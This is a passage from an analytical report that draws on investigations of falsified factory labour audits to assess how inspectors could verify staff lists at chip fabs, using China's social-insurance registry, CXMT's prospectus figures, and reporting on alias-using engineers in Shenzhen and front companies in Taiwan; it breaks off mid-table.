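Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), which draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors, describes audit visits that usually last one to a few days. The factory may know the exact date in advance, know only a window of possible dates, or get no notice. Auditors talk to the managers, then go through time cards and payroll. They check the workshops and dormitories for underage workers and blocked exits, and interview some workers, mostly on site. At a closing meeting they tell the managers what they found, and the auditing firm then sends a report to whoever paid for the audit.

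To check pay, the auditor compares the time card, the payroll and the worker's own account for the same month. Suppose a worker earns 10 yuan an hour and the time card shows 160 normal hours and 30 hours of weekday overtime, for which Chinese law requires at least one and a half times the normal wage. The payroll should then show 1,600 plus 450, or 2,050 yuan. If it does, and the worker mentions about 30 hours of overtime and roughly 2,000 yuan, the records pass. This agreement is useful only if the factory did not prepare all three accounts.

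Auditors have little time to detect falsified payrolls. A former representative of a European fashion brand said that an auditor with a day or two to check everything from wages to safety would probably see only "what the management brings". One supplier to 70 brands paid between $645 and $3,700 per audit, according to research cited by Human Rights Watch.

### Two sets of books

Managers can pass a labour audit by showing auditors a second, false set of records. *Why ethical sourcing means show and tell* (Foster and Harney, 2005), a Financial Times investigation, described a large garment factory in Guangdong province where six employees produced such records. Some punched time cards that showed shorter hours than people had worked, and one created a matching payroll on a computer. The forgeries were nearly indistinguishable from the genuine records. At a toy factory, workers rubbed false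 time cards in dirt to make them look used.

Factories could also hire consultants to help them deceive auditors. In BusinessWeek's *Secrets, Lies, And Sweatshops* (2006), an administrator at Ningbo Beifa, a pen maker with 3,000 workers, said that a consultant had phoned before a Wal-Mart audit and offered to help the factory pass for $5,000. The consultant advised Beifa on how to make convincing records and get workers with grievances out of the building. The administrator said Beifa passed without changing its practices. The company's lawyer confirmed that it had hired the consulting firm but denied any dishonesty.

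Fifteen years later, reporters interviewed five Chinese consulting firms for the South China Morning Post's *Bribes, fake factories and forged documents* (2021). All five said the factory would have to bribe the auditor. Some consultants had software that could produce documents for a whole team of workers in 90 seconds.

A program can produce matching payroll, attendance and training files for any number of people, because it generates them all from the same invented facts. This weakens one argument for reconciliation, that a state would struggle to keep thousands of false engineers consistent across many records. The forger's main difficulty is with records that somebody else made, or that the factory made before it knew an auditor would read them.

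Even a careless forgery can go undetected if auditors accept the first excuse. One consultant described on a blog how he hid underage workers at a leather factory in Guangzhou. He had their identity cards altered at a print shop before the auditors saw them, and told the auditors that the earlier employee list had been an "input mistake". Inspectors at a fab will hear the same explanation, and it will often be true, so they should ask for evidence of when and how the mistake arose.

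### Coached workers, back doors and show factories

Interviews can expose a false time card because workers know their own hours. The Guangdong manager told the Financial Times that he stood outside the door during interviews and prayed. Other managers coached their staff for the interviews. A notice in a Guangzhou shoe factory listed the weekly hours each customer required, with an instruction to supervisors to "educate the workers well to avoid telling the client the truth".

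Some workers cooperate because they expect to lose their jobs if the customer leaves. Garment workers in Asia gave this reason to Transparentem, a non-profit group that investigates supply chains, for its report *Hidden Harm* (2021). The report also cites a 2018 survey in which 40% of 203 auditors from 16 countries said they had met workers who seemed to have been coached. One auditor told Human Rights Watch that when workers denied doing overtime, he asked whether they had gone to the pagoda on Sunday. An auditor who suspects that an engineer has been diverted might similarly ask colleagues which person dealt with the last fault on that engineer's machine.

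Factories also hid workers from auditors. BusinessWeek obtained a Guangzhou fabric factory's instructions for surprise audits. Administrators were to send underage workers and those without identification out through the back door and tell them not to loiter near the dormitory. A compliance manager for a multinational company asked to see behind a locked door in a Shenzhen toy factory and found a second workshop, where a girl who looked under 16 tried to hide behind her co-workers.

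In the terms used for a fab, these were unlisted workers. A surprise visit works less well against them than against diverted workers, because unlisted workers can leave by a back door in minutes. Inspectors looking for them would need to watch the exits before announcing themselves.

The South China Morning Post reported that consultants sometimes deceived auditors by taking them to a "show factory", someone else's plant that was more likely to meet the standard. A Nike-commissioned study of 569 factories found that some sent part of their production to unauthorised contractors, which Nike did not oversee.

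A state could hardly pass off one advanced fab as another, because inspectors would know the building's location and its machines. A secret fab is more like an unauthorised contractor. A brand receives everything its supplier makes, including the contractor's share, so it can compare the deliveries with what the declared factory could produce. Inspectors could not make the same comparison, because a secret fab would not deliver its chips to them.

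### How many audits relied on bad records

The largest body of evidence comes from Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations at Cornell University, and his colleagues. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* reports that they obtained 40,458 audits and found about 45% unreliable. An unnamed auditing company supplied the data, which covered 2011 to 2017, according to the Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'*. The South China Morning Post gives the rate for toys.

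| Audits | Share unreliable |
| --- | --- |
| All 40,458, in 13 countries | About 45% |
| The 31,652 in China and India | More than half |
| China alone | More than half |
| Clothing factories | 41% |
| Toy factories | More than 60%, the highest of any industry |

If more than half of the audits in China and India were unreliable, no more than about 27% of those in the other 11 countries combined can have been unreliable.

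The summary in The Conversation uses the phrase "falsified or unreliable information" without defining either term. The category seems wider than forgery, since ICIJ's *Audits aimed at flagging labor abuses are designed to fail, investigation finds* puts the falsified share at almost a third. The rest may have involved missing or contradictory records. The rate is a share of audits, so 45% does not mean that 45% of payroll entries were false. If the auditors judged reliability, they would have counted any forgery that fooled them as reliable, and the true share would be higher.

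In the toy industry, unreliable audits showed better conditions than reliable ones. They showed an average week of 53 hours and correct pay for 96% of workers, compared with 60 hours and 79% in reliable audits. An inspector who trusted the factories with the best records would therefore have been misled. Factories with worse conditions probably had more reason to forge records, so the gap may understate how much they hid.

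Other figures also suggest that falsification is common, though some rest on weak evidence. The Fair Labor Association, a monitoring group, found fake wage records at 40% of the suppliers it audited in 2010, according to Transparentem. An anonymous compliance manager told BusinessWeek that the share of Chinese suppliers caught with false payrolls had risen from 46% to 75% in four years, which could reflect better detection as well as more forgery. A whistle-blower showed the South China Morning Post ten audit reports with passing grades, none of which mentioned inconsistent records or underpayment. Follow-up checks found incomplete time sheets at nine of the factories and unlawful or unverifiable wages at all ten, though the ten may have been chosen because they were bad.

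Nearly all of this falsification concerned hours and wages. The workers existed and worked longer than the records showed, whereas a padded staff list would overstate the work done. The closest practice to inventing ghost employees occurred where the real workers were too young or had no papers, and the consultants made up documents for a legitimate workforce. Even there, the false names covered for people who were in the building, as the borrowed identity did at the Antwerp warehouse.

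Fabs also differ from the factories in these studies, which often made cheap goods at short notice for customers who kept demanding lower prices. BusinessWeek noted that plants owned directly by companies such as Motorola and General Electric had generally avoided accusations of mistreating their staff. A fab might therefore keep more accurate records. But where factories commonly falsify time records to save money, finding some false records at a fab would be weak evidence that its engineers were working elsewhere.

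### Comparing payroll with records kept for other reasons

Audits of a toy factory and a lamp factory show how auditors detected convincing forged records. At Zhongshan Tat Shing Toys, the time sheets showed each worker doing eight hours a day from Monday to Friday and eight on Saturday at double pay. Workers in one section told auditors that most of them worked three to five more hours each day without overtime pay, and that the factory kept another set of records. At Young Sun Lighting, managers said there was no overtime, and the time sheets and payroll matched their account. Auditors found other records at the site and elsewhere that, along with interviews, showed an extra three to five hours of work a day. Young Sun denied breaking its customers' rules.

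Daryl Brown, then head of ethics at the clothing company Liz Claiborne, told the Financial Times that unusually low hours made his auditors suspicious, and that they could sometimes get a rough idea of the true hours from production records. A factory needs those records to know what it has made and when it can ship, so falsifying them makes the business harder to run.

If a factory makes N items that each take t hours of labour, it needs about N × t hours of work, which should be close to the hours H on the time cards. Suppose the time cards show 300 workers at 40 hours each for a week, so H is 12,000. If the production log for that week shows 36,000 items at 27 minutes each, the work took 16,200 hours, which is 4,200 more than recorded, or 14 per worker. Managers might say that a new machine has cut the time per item or that a contractor did some of the work. Auditors could test these explanations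 by timing the job or asking for the contractor's invoices.

A padded staff list would produce the opposite gap, with more declared hours than the work required. That gap is harder to interpret, because an overstaffed factory with an accurate list would show it too. In a fab, where machines do most of the processing, output is an even poorer guide to the number of staff (the worked example later covers the records a fab keeps).

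Entries that give names and times are more useful than totals. If a mechanic signed a repair slip at nine in the evening, a time card that shows the mechanic leaving at half past five that day is wrong. Canteen purchases could serve the same purpose if workers paid with a personal card. To find a ghost employee or a diverted worker, inspectors would look for gaps in these records, for example an engineer on full pay who has not signed a repair slip or bought a canteen lunch in six months. Several such gaps together would justify asking to see the person.

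Brown warned that some factories knew to falsify the production records too. Inspectors would do best to vary which records they ask for and choose the dates after they arrive. Forging every repair slip from the past two years takes far more work than forging a March payroll that the factory knows the auditor will request.

Managers also find it hard to prepare for interviews held away from the factory. Transparentem always conducts these without the employer's knowledge and in the worker's own language. But they take time and money, and only 10% of 250 fashion brands in a 2020 survey reported that their audits included any. An auditing expert told Human Rights Watch about an investigation of one Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days, covered several factories and dormitories, and included off-site interviews. It found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers, a result he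 considered beyond comparison with that of an ordinary audit. A fab with thousands of employees would need closer to 100 staff days than a two-day visit.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some bad audits were the auditors' fault. An auditor in Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that she submitted a report with more than 20 findings and her supervisor returned it with nine, because the brand wanted the factory to pass. Suppliers who choose their own auditors can also shop around for a lenient one.

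*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The two-year experiment involved 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. Some 240 plants carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies re-checked a random selection of the audit reports, and in the second year auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

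Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants received a false certificate of compliance. The plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers had assigned plants to the two systems at random, the results are good evidence that the reform caused these changes. But the reform combined several measures, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

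A more recent experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, separated the effect of being chosen by the supplier from the effect of being paid by it. Participants playing auditors were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially when the information suggested poor conditions. Payment alone made no difference. The lenient auditors were no more likely than others to believe that the supplier behaved well, so they seem to have been returning a favour.

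This only partly matches the field evidence. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2015) analysed nearly 17,000 real audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. In practice, suppliers who pay for an audit often also choose the auditor, which could explain the difference. If so, the inspected state's power to veto individual inspectors would matter more in a fab agreement than whether it contributed to their salaries.

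Short and colleagues also found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, and when their team was less experienced or less trained. Familiarity may make auditors sympathetic, or the factory may have fixed what they found last time. Rotating inspectors would guard against sympathy, but it would also remove inspectors who have met a fab's engineers and can notice when somebody else answers to an engineer's name. The inspectorate could keep photographs of the engineers from each visit and pass them to the next team.

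The Gujarat re-checks would be harder to copy for headcounts than for chimney emissions. A second agency can sample the same chimney, but a second team counting staff two weeks later may find a different shift, or diverted workers who have since returned. Re-checking how the first team handled its evidence would work better. A second team could draw its own sample of names from the same dated records and see whether it reached the same verdicts.

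### When the state obstructs the audit

The factories in these cases were deceiving private customers, who had no legal power to enter a building or compel a witness but could take their orders elsewhere. Wal-Mart, for example, permanently banned 141 factories in 2005. A treaty inspectorate might have stronger rights of access on paper, but it could not switch to another country's fab if it was dissatisfied. It would also face a government that could forge records outside the factory. Private auditors rarely had that problem, because local officials in China tended to overlook violations, including employers' failure to insure their workers, rather than help fabricate the evidence.

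Audits in Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, are closer to the treaty case. *Uncovering Audit Deception* (Broach, 2022) cites US State Department advice that audits there are likely to be unreliable because auditors are harassed and extensive surveillance can keep workers from speaking freely. Broach, an analyst at Transparentem, concludes that accurate auditing may be impossible in some political settings, whatever the method. When Volkswagen commissioned an audit of its factory in the region, the auditors "grossly violated" the worker-interview rules of the labour standard they were using, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *An Assessment of the Audit of Volkswagen's Controversial Factory in Xinjiang*.

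Off-site interviews lose much of their value when workers fear the police, because talking at home is no safer for them than talking in the factory. Engineers who have emigrated could speak more freely, but only about the period before they left.

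## China's social-insurance registry as a check on staff lists

Inspectors could use China's social-insurance registry to test whether the people on a fab's staff list exist, have the careers the list gives them and work for the company that claims to employ them. The government keeps this registry, so a factory cannot rewrite it alone, unlike the payrolls that misled factory auditors. China is a natural test case because discussions of secret fabs concern it more often than any other state.

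### What the registry records

The National People's Congress's *Social Insurance Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) establishes old-age, medical, work-injury, unemployment and maternity insurance. Every employee must join the old-age insurance scheme. The employer contributes a fixed percentage of its payroll, and the employee pays a percentage of their wage into a personal account.

The State Council's *社会保险经办条例* (2023), a regulation on how agencies run social insurance, makes a citizen's lifelong identity number their social-security number as well. Under the regulation, an employer registers for social insurance when it registers as a business. A contribution record therefore links a person, an employer, a month and a wage, and the law requires a worker's pension record to be transferred when they move to another district.

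The wage in the registry can be lower than the real one. Under pension rules published by Shenzhen's justice bureau, contributions depend on the previous month's pay, but only up to three times the local average wage. If that average were 14,000 yuan a month, engineers earning 50,000 and 90,000 would both appear at 42,000. The registry could therefore show that both are well paid, but not which one the fab values more.

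Income-tax filings fill this gap. A 1999 regulation, the State Council's *社会保险费征缴暂行条例*, let each province decide who collected social-insurance contributions. In 2018 the central government decided to give collection to the tax authorities, and most of the remaining provinces had switched by the end of 2020. Employers also send the tax authorities a monthly income-tax return with each employee's full pay. Employees' own insurance contributions are deductible from that pay. This return and the social-insurance filing should name largely the same people. The tax authorities' phone app also shows people which companies claim to employ them and lets them dispute a false entry.

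Outsiders see far less. Companies file yearly reports with the market regulator, which publishes the number of people each company insures but not their names. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose more.

### One chipmaker's numbers

CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and has three fabs in Hefei and Beijing. Its shares began trading in Shanghai on 27 July 2026, according to its listing notice, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026). Its share prospectus, *招股说明书* (2025), compares the number of staff with the number of people for whom CXMT paid social insurance, and also gives the number in the housing fund, a savings scheme that helps workers buy homes.

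| Date | Employees | Insured | Insured minus employees | In the housing fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2022 | 8,303 | 8,223 | −80 | 7,694 |
| End of 2023 | 9,605 | 9,608 | +3 | 9,202 |
| End of 2024 | 13,858 | 13,901 | +43 | 13,510 |
| 30 June 2025 | 15,300 | 15,378 | +78 | 14,918 |

In June 2025 CXMT was insuring 78 more people than it employed. The company says it had already paid that month's contributions for some employees who then left. Staff turnover is a simpler explanation than insurance for people who never worked there. If a tenth of its staff left each year, about 130 would leave in an average month.

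Other differences reduce the insured count. CXMT does not pay contributions for retired people it has rehired. New employees may arrive after the monthly deadline, or their previous employer may already have paid for that month. The company also mentions its foreign and Taiwanese staff. Let a be the number of employees it does not insure, and b the number of insured people who are no longer employees. Then

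insured − employees = b − a

CXMT doesn't publish how many people appear in only one of the two records, the staff list or the social-insurance registry. The totals for June 2025 differ by 78, but if 200 people were missing from one record and 278 from the other, inspectors would have 478 people to ask about. The 2023 totals differ by only 3, but 200 people could have been missing from one record and 203 from the other. Inspectors would therefore need to compare names as well as totals. They should also do this for several consecutive months, because a new employee ought to appear in the next month's contributions and someone who has left ought to disappear from them.

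These totals cover the whole group, so they cannot be used to check a single fab's staff list. They do suggest that a large Chinese chipmaker insures nearly all its direct employees, so an uninsured engineer would be unusual enough to investigate.

One of the registry's main advantages is that twenty years of contributions would be very hard to forge, but few CXMT employees can have a record that long because the workforce is young. In June 2025, 9,562 employees were 30 or younger, and only 958 were over 40. A forger might need only three years of entries for an invented 27-year-old engineer.

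Better evidence exists abroad for some senior staff. Of the five people CXMT names as its core technical staff, one worked for the American memory maker Micron in Singapore for almost 17 years, and another worked for Samsung in South Korea for over seven. Micron and Samsung, or the pension agencies in Singapore and South Korea, could confirm those years of employment without using Chinese records.

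### Why the registered employer may differ

Even if a staff list is accurate, the registry will show a different employer for many of the people on it. Most of the reasons are harmless, and inspectors could check each one against another document.

| Situation | What the registry shows | What could confirm the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour dispatch | The dispatch agency | The agency's contract with the fab, with names |
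| Outsourcing | The contractor or equipment supplier | Service contract, invoices and gate passes |
| Employee based in another city | A local agency that pays the contributions | The fab's payments to the agency and the employee's contract |
| Group company | The parent or a sister company | Transfer order and the group's payroll |
| Rehired retiree | A pensioner, with no current contributions | Pension payments and the new contract |
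| Recent move | The previous employer | The next month's record |

Chinese rules allow labour dispatch only for temporary, auxiliary or substitute jobs and cap dispatched workers at 10% of a company's total workforce, so a company with 15,300 direct employees could use up to 1,700 of them. The cap does not cover outsourcing, where a contractor both employs and supervises the workers. An equipment supplier's engineer may spend years in a fab's cleanroom without appearing in the fab's contributions. CXMT also outsources the packaging of its chips and some of the testing, and people who do that work in other companies' plants do not belong on its fabs' lists.

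The contract does not always determine who the real employer is. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court Clarifies Employment Boundaries* (2025) describes cases that China's highest court published to show lower courts how to confirm an employment relationship. An inspectorate would need its own rule, and the simplest would be to list everyone who regularly works in the building, with a separate column for the legal employer.

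Managers also move between companies in the same group. CXMT's president has held posts at three of its companies since 2017, and each move could have changed the registered employer. Its chairman draws no pay from CXMT and also chairs GigaDevice, a chip company that owns some of CXMT's shares. Checking the staff list against the registry would correctly flag the chairman as possibly working elsewhere, but that is already public.

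Rehired retirees are a more serious difficulty. They may be among a fab's most experienced people (CXMT's general manager was born in 1953), yet they can work without anyone paying pension contributions for them. If inspectors use the registry to check where each member of the closed group of past fab staff works now, it will show a retired process engineer as drawing a pension, whether the engineer is at home or running a furnace at a secret site. China's retirement ages have been low by international standards, at 60 for men and 50 or 55 for most women until a gradual rise began in 2025. Inspectors would need to visit a sample of recent retirees instead of subtracting them all from the residual pool.

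### Guakao

Some false entries come from *guakao* (roughly, "hanging on"), a practice unrelated to secret projects in which a firm pays social insurance for someone who does not work there, usually with that person's money and for a fee. Several large cities require newcomers to have an unbroken run of local contributions before they can buy a flat or apply for a car number plate, so a person without a local job may pay a firm to list them as an employee.

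In guakao, contributions are paid for a real person who doesn't do the job on record. A state could pad a staff list the same way, and the existing trade shows that people will lend their names for modest rewards. The trade also gives the state a plausible excuse. If inspectors found 40 people on a fab's contribution record who had never entered the building, managers could blame a corrupt personnel clerk. Inspectors could test that excuse by looking for fees paid to the clerk, and by checking whether the 40 were random acquaintances or were all listed as specialists in the same scarce process.

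Chinese officials have used the registry against a related fraud. Construction firms need a certain number of licensed engineers, and some rented licences from people who worked elsewhere. In late 2018 the housing ministry and six other departments began comparing the employer on an engineer's licence with the one paying their social insurance. They treated a mismatch as grounds for investigation and later listed harmless exceptions, including retirees and university staff who worked for their university's own design firm. The parties to a fab agreement could use the same method and agree on a list of exceptions beforehand. But the comparison would have missed an engineer whose licence and insurance were both registered with a firm the engineer never visited.

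### How completely employers pay

Chinese employers have often avoided contributions, so an employee may be missing from the registry only because the company wanted to save money. Nyland, Smyth and Zhu (2006), in *What Determines the Extent to Which Employers Will Comply*, used firm-level data from Shanghai to study how compliance varied with firm size and other characteristics. Maitra, Neilsen and colleagues, in *Firm Compliance with Social Insurance Obligations*, used the Shanghai labour bureau's audits from 2001 and 2002 to study why firms paid what they owed, or more, when they could expect little punishment.

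One explanation tested was that, after a first audit, the bureau might leave some firms mostly alone and pursue others aggressively. A firm might then pay what it owed to avoid being pursued, even if the fine for a single offence was small. A fab inspectorate could apply similar pressure without any power to fine, by checking a fab every month until it had explained its mismatches and then returning to occasional visits.

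Shanghai has run audits for a quarter of a century, but evasion continues. According to Sixth Tone, a news site based in Shanghai, workers contribute about 10% of their wages and employers another 20% to 28%. If a worker earning 10,000 yuan a month and their employer agreed to skip the payments, they could share 3,000 to 3,800 yuan a month. An official quoted in China Daily's *SPC clarifies mandatory social insurance payment obligation* (2025) said that "a few companies" did not contribute and that some workers asked for cash instead. The European Chamber's *New Interpretation on Labor Laws* (2025) calls such deals a common practice, but neither source gives a rate.

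The Supreme People's Court tried to end these deals with an interpretation that took effect on 1 September 2025. It invalidates any agreement to forgo contributions and requires an employer to compensate a worker who resigns because of one, according to Caixin's *China's Top Court Reaffirms Worker Rights in Social Insurance Disputes* (2025). In one case the court published with the interpretation, a security guard had signed a contract waiving his insurance. The judges held that the waiver was void and that he was entitled to quit over the missing payments.

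The new rule should bring more unlisted workers into the registry, because each of them can now gain by exposing the employer. It does not help detect ghost employees or diverted workers, because someone is already paying their contributions. At a fab, the workers still missing from the registry will probably be guards, cleaners and other contract staff more than engineers. Inspectors mainly interested in engineers could tolerate those gaps if they checked that people described as cleaners actually worked as cleaners.

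### Phantom staff on public payrolls

China's government has had trouble finding ghost employees in its own offices. It removed 162,629 of them from public payrolls during a campaign against corruption and waste that began in 2013, according to Xinhua's *China removes 160,000 phantom staff on payroll* (2014). The provinces of Hebei (55,793), Sichuan (28,466) and Henan (15,022) accounted for 61% of the total.

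News reports differ on who the phantom officials were. Xinhua wrote that those in Hebei had never worked for their pay, while the NZ Herald described people who kept drawing salaries after leaving their posts. Radio Free Asia's *China Cancels Paychecks of 160,000 'Phantom' Officials* reported that some were believed to be friends or relatives of working officials. The campaign also covered universities and state-controlled financial companies.

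The official count is probably too low. It includes only people whom officials removed, and in Beijing they had found 531 phantom staff but removed 327 (China Daily, *Report says 162,629 'phantom' staffers taken off govt payrolls*, 2014). Shanghai and Tibet reported none. Shanghai is unlikely to have had none, given its size and the more than 55,000 in Hebei, so the provincial figures presumably also depend on how hard officials looked and what they chose to report.

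The central government's 2013 campaign to find absent employees on public payrolls is weak evidence about the registry. The Social Insurance Law leaves civil servants' pensions to separate rules, so many of these people may never have had an ordinary contribution record. But the campaign does show that public employers in China can pay large numbers of absent people until someone in authority decides to look. If the central government had padded a fab's staff list itself, local officials would have good reason to ignore the false entries.

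### A registry the state could forge

The inspected state controls this registry, but several agencies hold parts of it. The human resources ministry oversees pension, injury and unemployment insurance, a separate administration oversees medical and maternity insurance, and local offices do the daily work. The tax authorities hold a third set of records. An ordinary fraudster could hardly alter all of these, but the government's top leaders could order the agencies to do it.

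Software could generate the false registry entries in an afternoon, much as consultants' software produced matching factory payrolls. Twenty years of monthly entries for five types of insurance come to 1,200 per person, or about 3.5 million for the 2,880 false names in the earlier example. Inspectors would not notice 2,880 extra people in the published totals, because the scheme has hundreds of millions of members.

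Evidence outside the contribution file would be harder to fabricate. An invented 45-year-old engineer would have two decades of medical cover but no hospital bills or prescriptions, unless the forger also created records at real hospitals, where doctors might be asked about the patient. The engineer would also need former colleagues at each previous employer. A forger could keep the story simple by inventing healthy people who had spent their whole careers at one defunct state company, but dozens of such people on one fab's list would look suspicious.

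Workers provide another check, because the law entitles everyone to see their own contribution record and to oversee what their employer pays for them. *中国社会保险制度* (2024), an evaluation of the law by a Chinese research group, criticises the principle that people who pay more and for longer receive more, and recommends redesigning the system. But that principle helps inspectors by giving workers a reason to check their records. A real engineer might notice and complain if the state had moved their entry to another employer, though there would be no such complaint from an invented engineer.

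Backdated entries need care because some are legitimate. The law credits workers with certain years at state enterprises before the pension system existed, although they paid nothing at the time. People who reach retirement age with less than 15 years of contributions can pay for the missing years in a lump sum. Inspectors should therefore ask for both the month an entry covers and the day the agency recorded it. If the agency recorded the careers of 200 engineers in the year before the agreement, the state would have to explain why.

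A careful forger would also change the recording dates. The best defence would then be old copies, such as contribution certificates that workers had given to banks or foreign consulates years earlier. A digital fingerprint of the registry, like the one suggested earlier for a fab's payroll, would reveal only changes made after it was taken.

Inventing senior engineers is therefore a poor choice for a state that has so many real people available. It could avoid false registry entries by padding the list with new graduates, as described earlier, or by diverting experienced engineers who stay registered at the declared fab.

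Medical claims might occasionally reveal that engineers have been diverted to a secret site. The law provides for settling insured people's bills for treatment away from home, so the records can show where an engineer was treated. A single hospital bill from 900 kilometres away probably means that an engineer from Hefei was visiting family, but if thirty engineers from the same fab had bills from the same small town, inspectors would have reason to go there. Because medical records are sensitive, the agency could give inspectors only the number of claims in each town. A state that anticipated this check could open a clinic at the secret site and keep its patients out of the insurance system.

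### Legal limits on foreign access

Chinese law would not let foreign inspectors simply download the registry. The Social Insurance Law requires officials to keep personal information confidential. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires state bodies to store personal data in China and to carry out a security assessment before sending any abroad. It also bars anyone from giving personal data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without government approval. It is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as such an agency. But the law allows transfers under a treaty China has joined, so an agreement on fabs could itself provide the legal basis for sharing registry data.

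Secrecy law would be harder to accommodate. The state-secrets law, revised in 2024, covers defence matters and some science and technology, and officials decide what to classify. Even after China signed an agreement, officials could classify one department of a fab and withhold its staff's records. The agreement would need to list the fields that must stay open to inspectors, perhaps only identity number, employer and months of contribution, and specify what happens if the state classifies them anyway.

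Workers have the right to see their own records, so inspectors could use a less intrusive method. They could draw 100 names from the staff list and ask each person to open their contribution record on a phone and show the employers and dates. The agency would not have to hand over a database, and inspectors would see no records from outside the sample. The state could still send false pages to the phones, but employees could notice that their own work history was wrong. They might keep quiet out of fear, so inspectors should also ask about details the page does not contain, such as who their first supervisor was.

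For foreign staff, a short record may only mean a recent arrival. The Beijing Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *Provisional Measures for Foreigners Working in China to Participate in Social Insurance* requires employers to register them within 30 days of their work permit.

### Military and classified staff

Some secret employers appear to use the ordinary social-insurance system. A registration form from Guangdong's social-insurance agency has a question about whether the employer is a "secret unit" (*baomi danwei*). The form seems to be meant for public bodies, since it also covers authorised posts and state funding. If an employer answers yes, the agency might restrict who can see its records, and inspectors could then find no record of a person who was in fact insured.

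Serving soldiers have separate insurance under a 2012 law, and their service is added to their civilian record when they leave. The state could therefore move experienced chip engineers into the military, where they would no longer appear in current civilian contribution records, and could decline to explain their absence.

Inspectors could still count how many people disappear from the contribution records. If they had identity numbers for the closed group of past fab staff, they could ask the agency how many in each speciality had stopped contributing without retiring, dying, emigrating or registering as unemployed. Suppose that number had been about 10 a year among lithography engineers and rose to 150 in the year after an agreement. Inspectors would not know where the 150 had gone, but they could add them to the residual pool and ask the state for an explanation without demanding the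 name of a military site.

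## Chip engineers hidden behind false names and other employers

Employers in the chip industry have already hidden engineers in two ways. A secret project in Shenzhen gave its recruits false names. In Taiwan, Chinese companies hired engineers under their real names but concealed who employed them. A state staffing a secret fab could use either method.

### The Shenzhen compound

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines commercially, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip.

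One recruit, a veteran Chinese engineer from ASML, was surprised to receive an identification card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside the compound he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and he had instructions to call them by those names at work. The number of sources varies from detail to detail:

| Detail | Who told Reuters |
| --- | --- |
| The engineer received a card in a false name | One person, familiar with his recruitment |
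| He recognised colleagues and had to use their aliases | The same person |
| Other recruits also received false IDs | A second person, independently |
| Nobody outside could know that the recruits were there | Two people |
| Former ASML engineers built the prototype | Two people with knowledge of the project |
| Huawei coordinates a wider effort with thousands of engineers | The same two people and a third |
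| Some naturalised citizens of other countries received Chinese passports | Two further people |

All these sources are anonymous, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to requests for comment. Two sources reported the false IDs, but only one reported the meeting between old colleagues, and that person may not have been present. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) repeats the claim about fake names, but it summarizes the Reuters investigation and adds no further source.

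It is not known whether the false names also entered payroll or insurance records. The second source said the IDs were meant to hide recruits from other workers in the compound, and a site badge would be enough for that. If the IDs were only site badges, payroll and insurance records could still carry the real names. A national identity card with a new number would also affect insurance records, because that number is also the social-security number. The engineer would start a new contribution record under the alias, perhaps at age 55, and any contributions under the real name would stop.

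A late start in social-insurance contributions would be weak evidence against an engineer like this one, though, because he would have made no Chinese contributions under any name during his twenty years at ASML in the Netherlands. Checking with the foreign employer, as suggested earlier for CXMT's senior staff, would be a better test, because ASML would have no record of the alias.

The team included recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers. According to Reuters, recruiters sought them because they had sensitive knowledge and faced fewer professional constraints after leaving the company. These engineers would also be missing from the closed group of past fab staff suggested earlier, because they had worked for a foreign machine maker, not a Chinese fab. Inspectors would therefore need names from equipment suppliers too. ASML knows whom it employed, but European privacy laws limit its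 ability to track former employees.

The aliases did not work on people who had already met each other. Few engineers in any one country know the inner workings of EUV machines, so many of them are likely to know one another. An inspectorate could hire a few people from this field and send them to declared sites, where they might recognise an engineer using a false name. Fingerprints enrolled before an agreement would be more reliable than memory, but only for people whose prints inspectors already held.

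The project became known because people talked to reporters, not through any comparison of records. This supports the case for whistleblower programmes, but the story appeared months after the team finished the prototype and about six years into the government's drive for self-sufficiency in chips. Inspectors who relied on leaks might likewise not learn of a secret fab until after it had started production.

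Secrecy also limited what each worker could reveal. Huawei kept its semiconductor teams isolated from one another, and employees assigned to them often slept on site and could not go home during the work week. Such rules would make it hard to divert an engineer part-time, because someone confined to a secret site from Monday to Friday cannot also show up at a declared fab on those days. The state would have to explain the engineer's absence all week, send a substitute or falsify the badge log.

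Later reporting has not settled what the false names covered. In 2026, Reuters identified a Shanghai company, Aishengna, as the developer of a deep-ultraviolet lithography machine, but that machine is a separate project and uses an older technology than EUV.

### Taiwan's front companies

Taiwan requires companies from mainland China to get permission to do business there, and does not grant it for chip-design research. Chinese firms that want to hire Taiwanese designers therefore have a reason to hide. Lee reports for Reuters that the Investigation Bureau of Taiwan's justice ministry found that firms had set up under the names of foreign-funded shell companies or opened offices without authorisation.

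The bureau has announced its investigations in rounds. The figures below for 2022 come from Taiwan News, those for 2025 from Heise's *Taiwan* and Taipei Times' *Chinese tech firms probed for illegal operation in Taiwan* (2025), and those for 2026 from Lee and 黃's *17間陸資非法來台挖角！* (2026).

| Round | Chinese firms | Sites searched | People questioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2022 | 10 | – | Nearly 70 |
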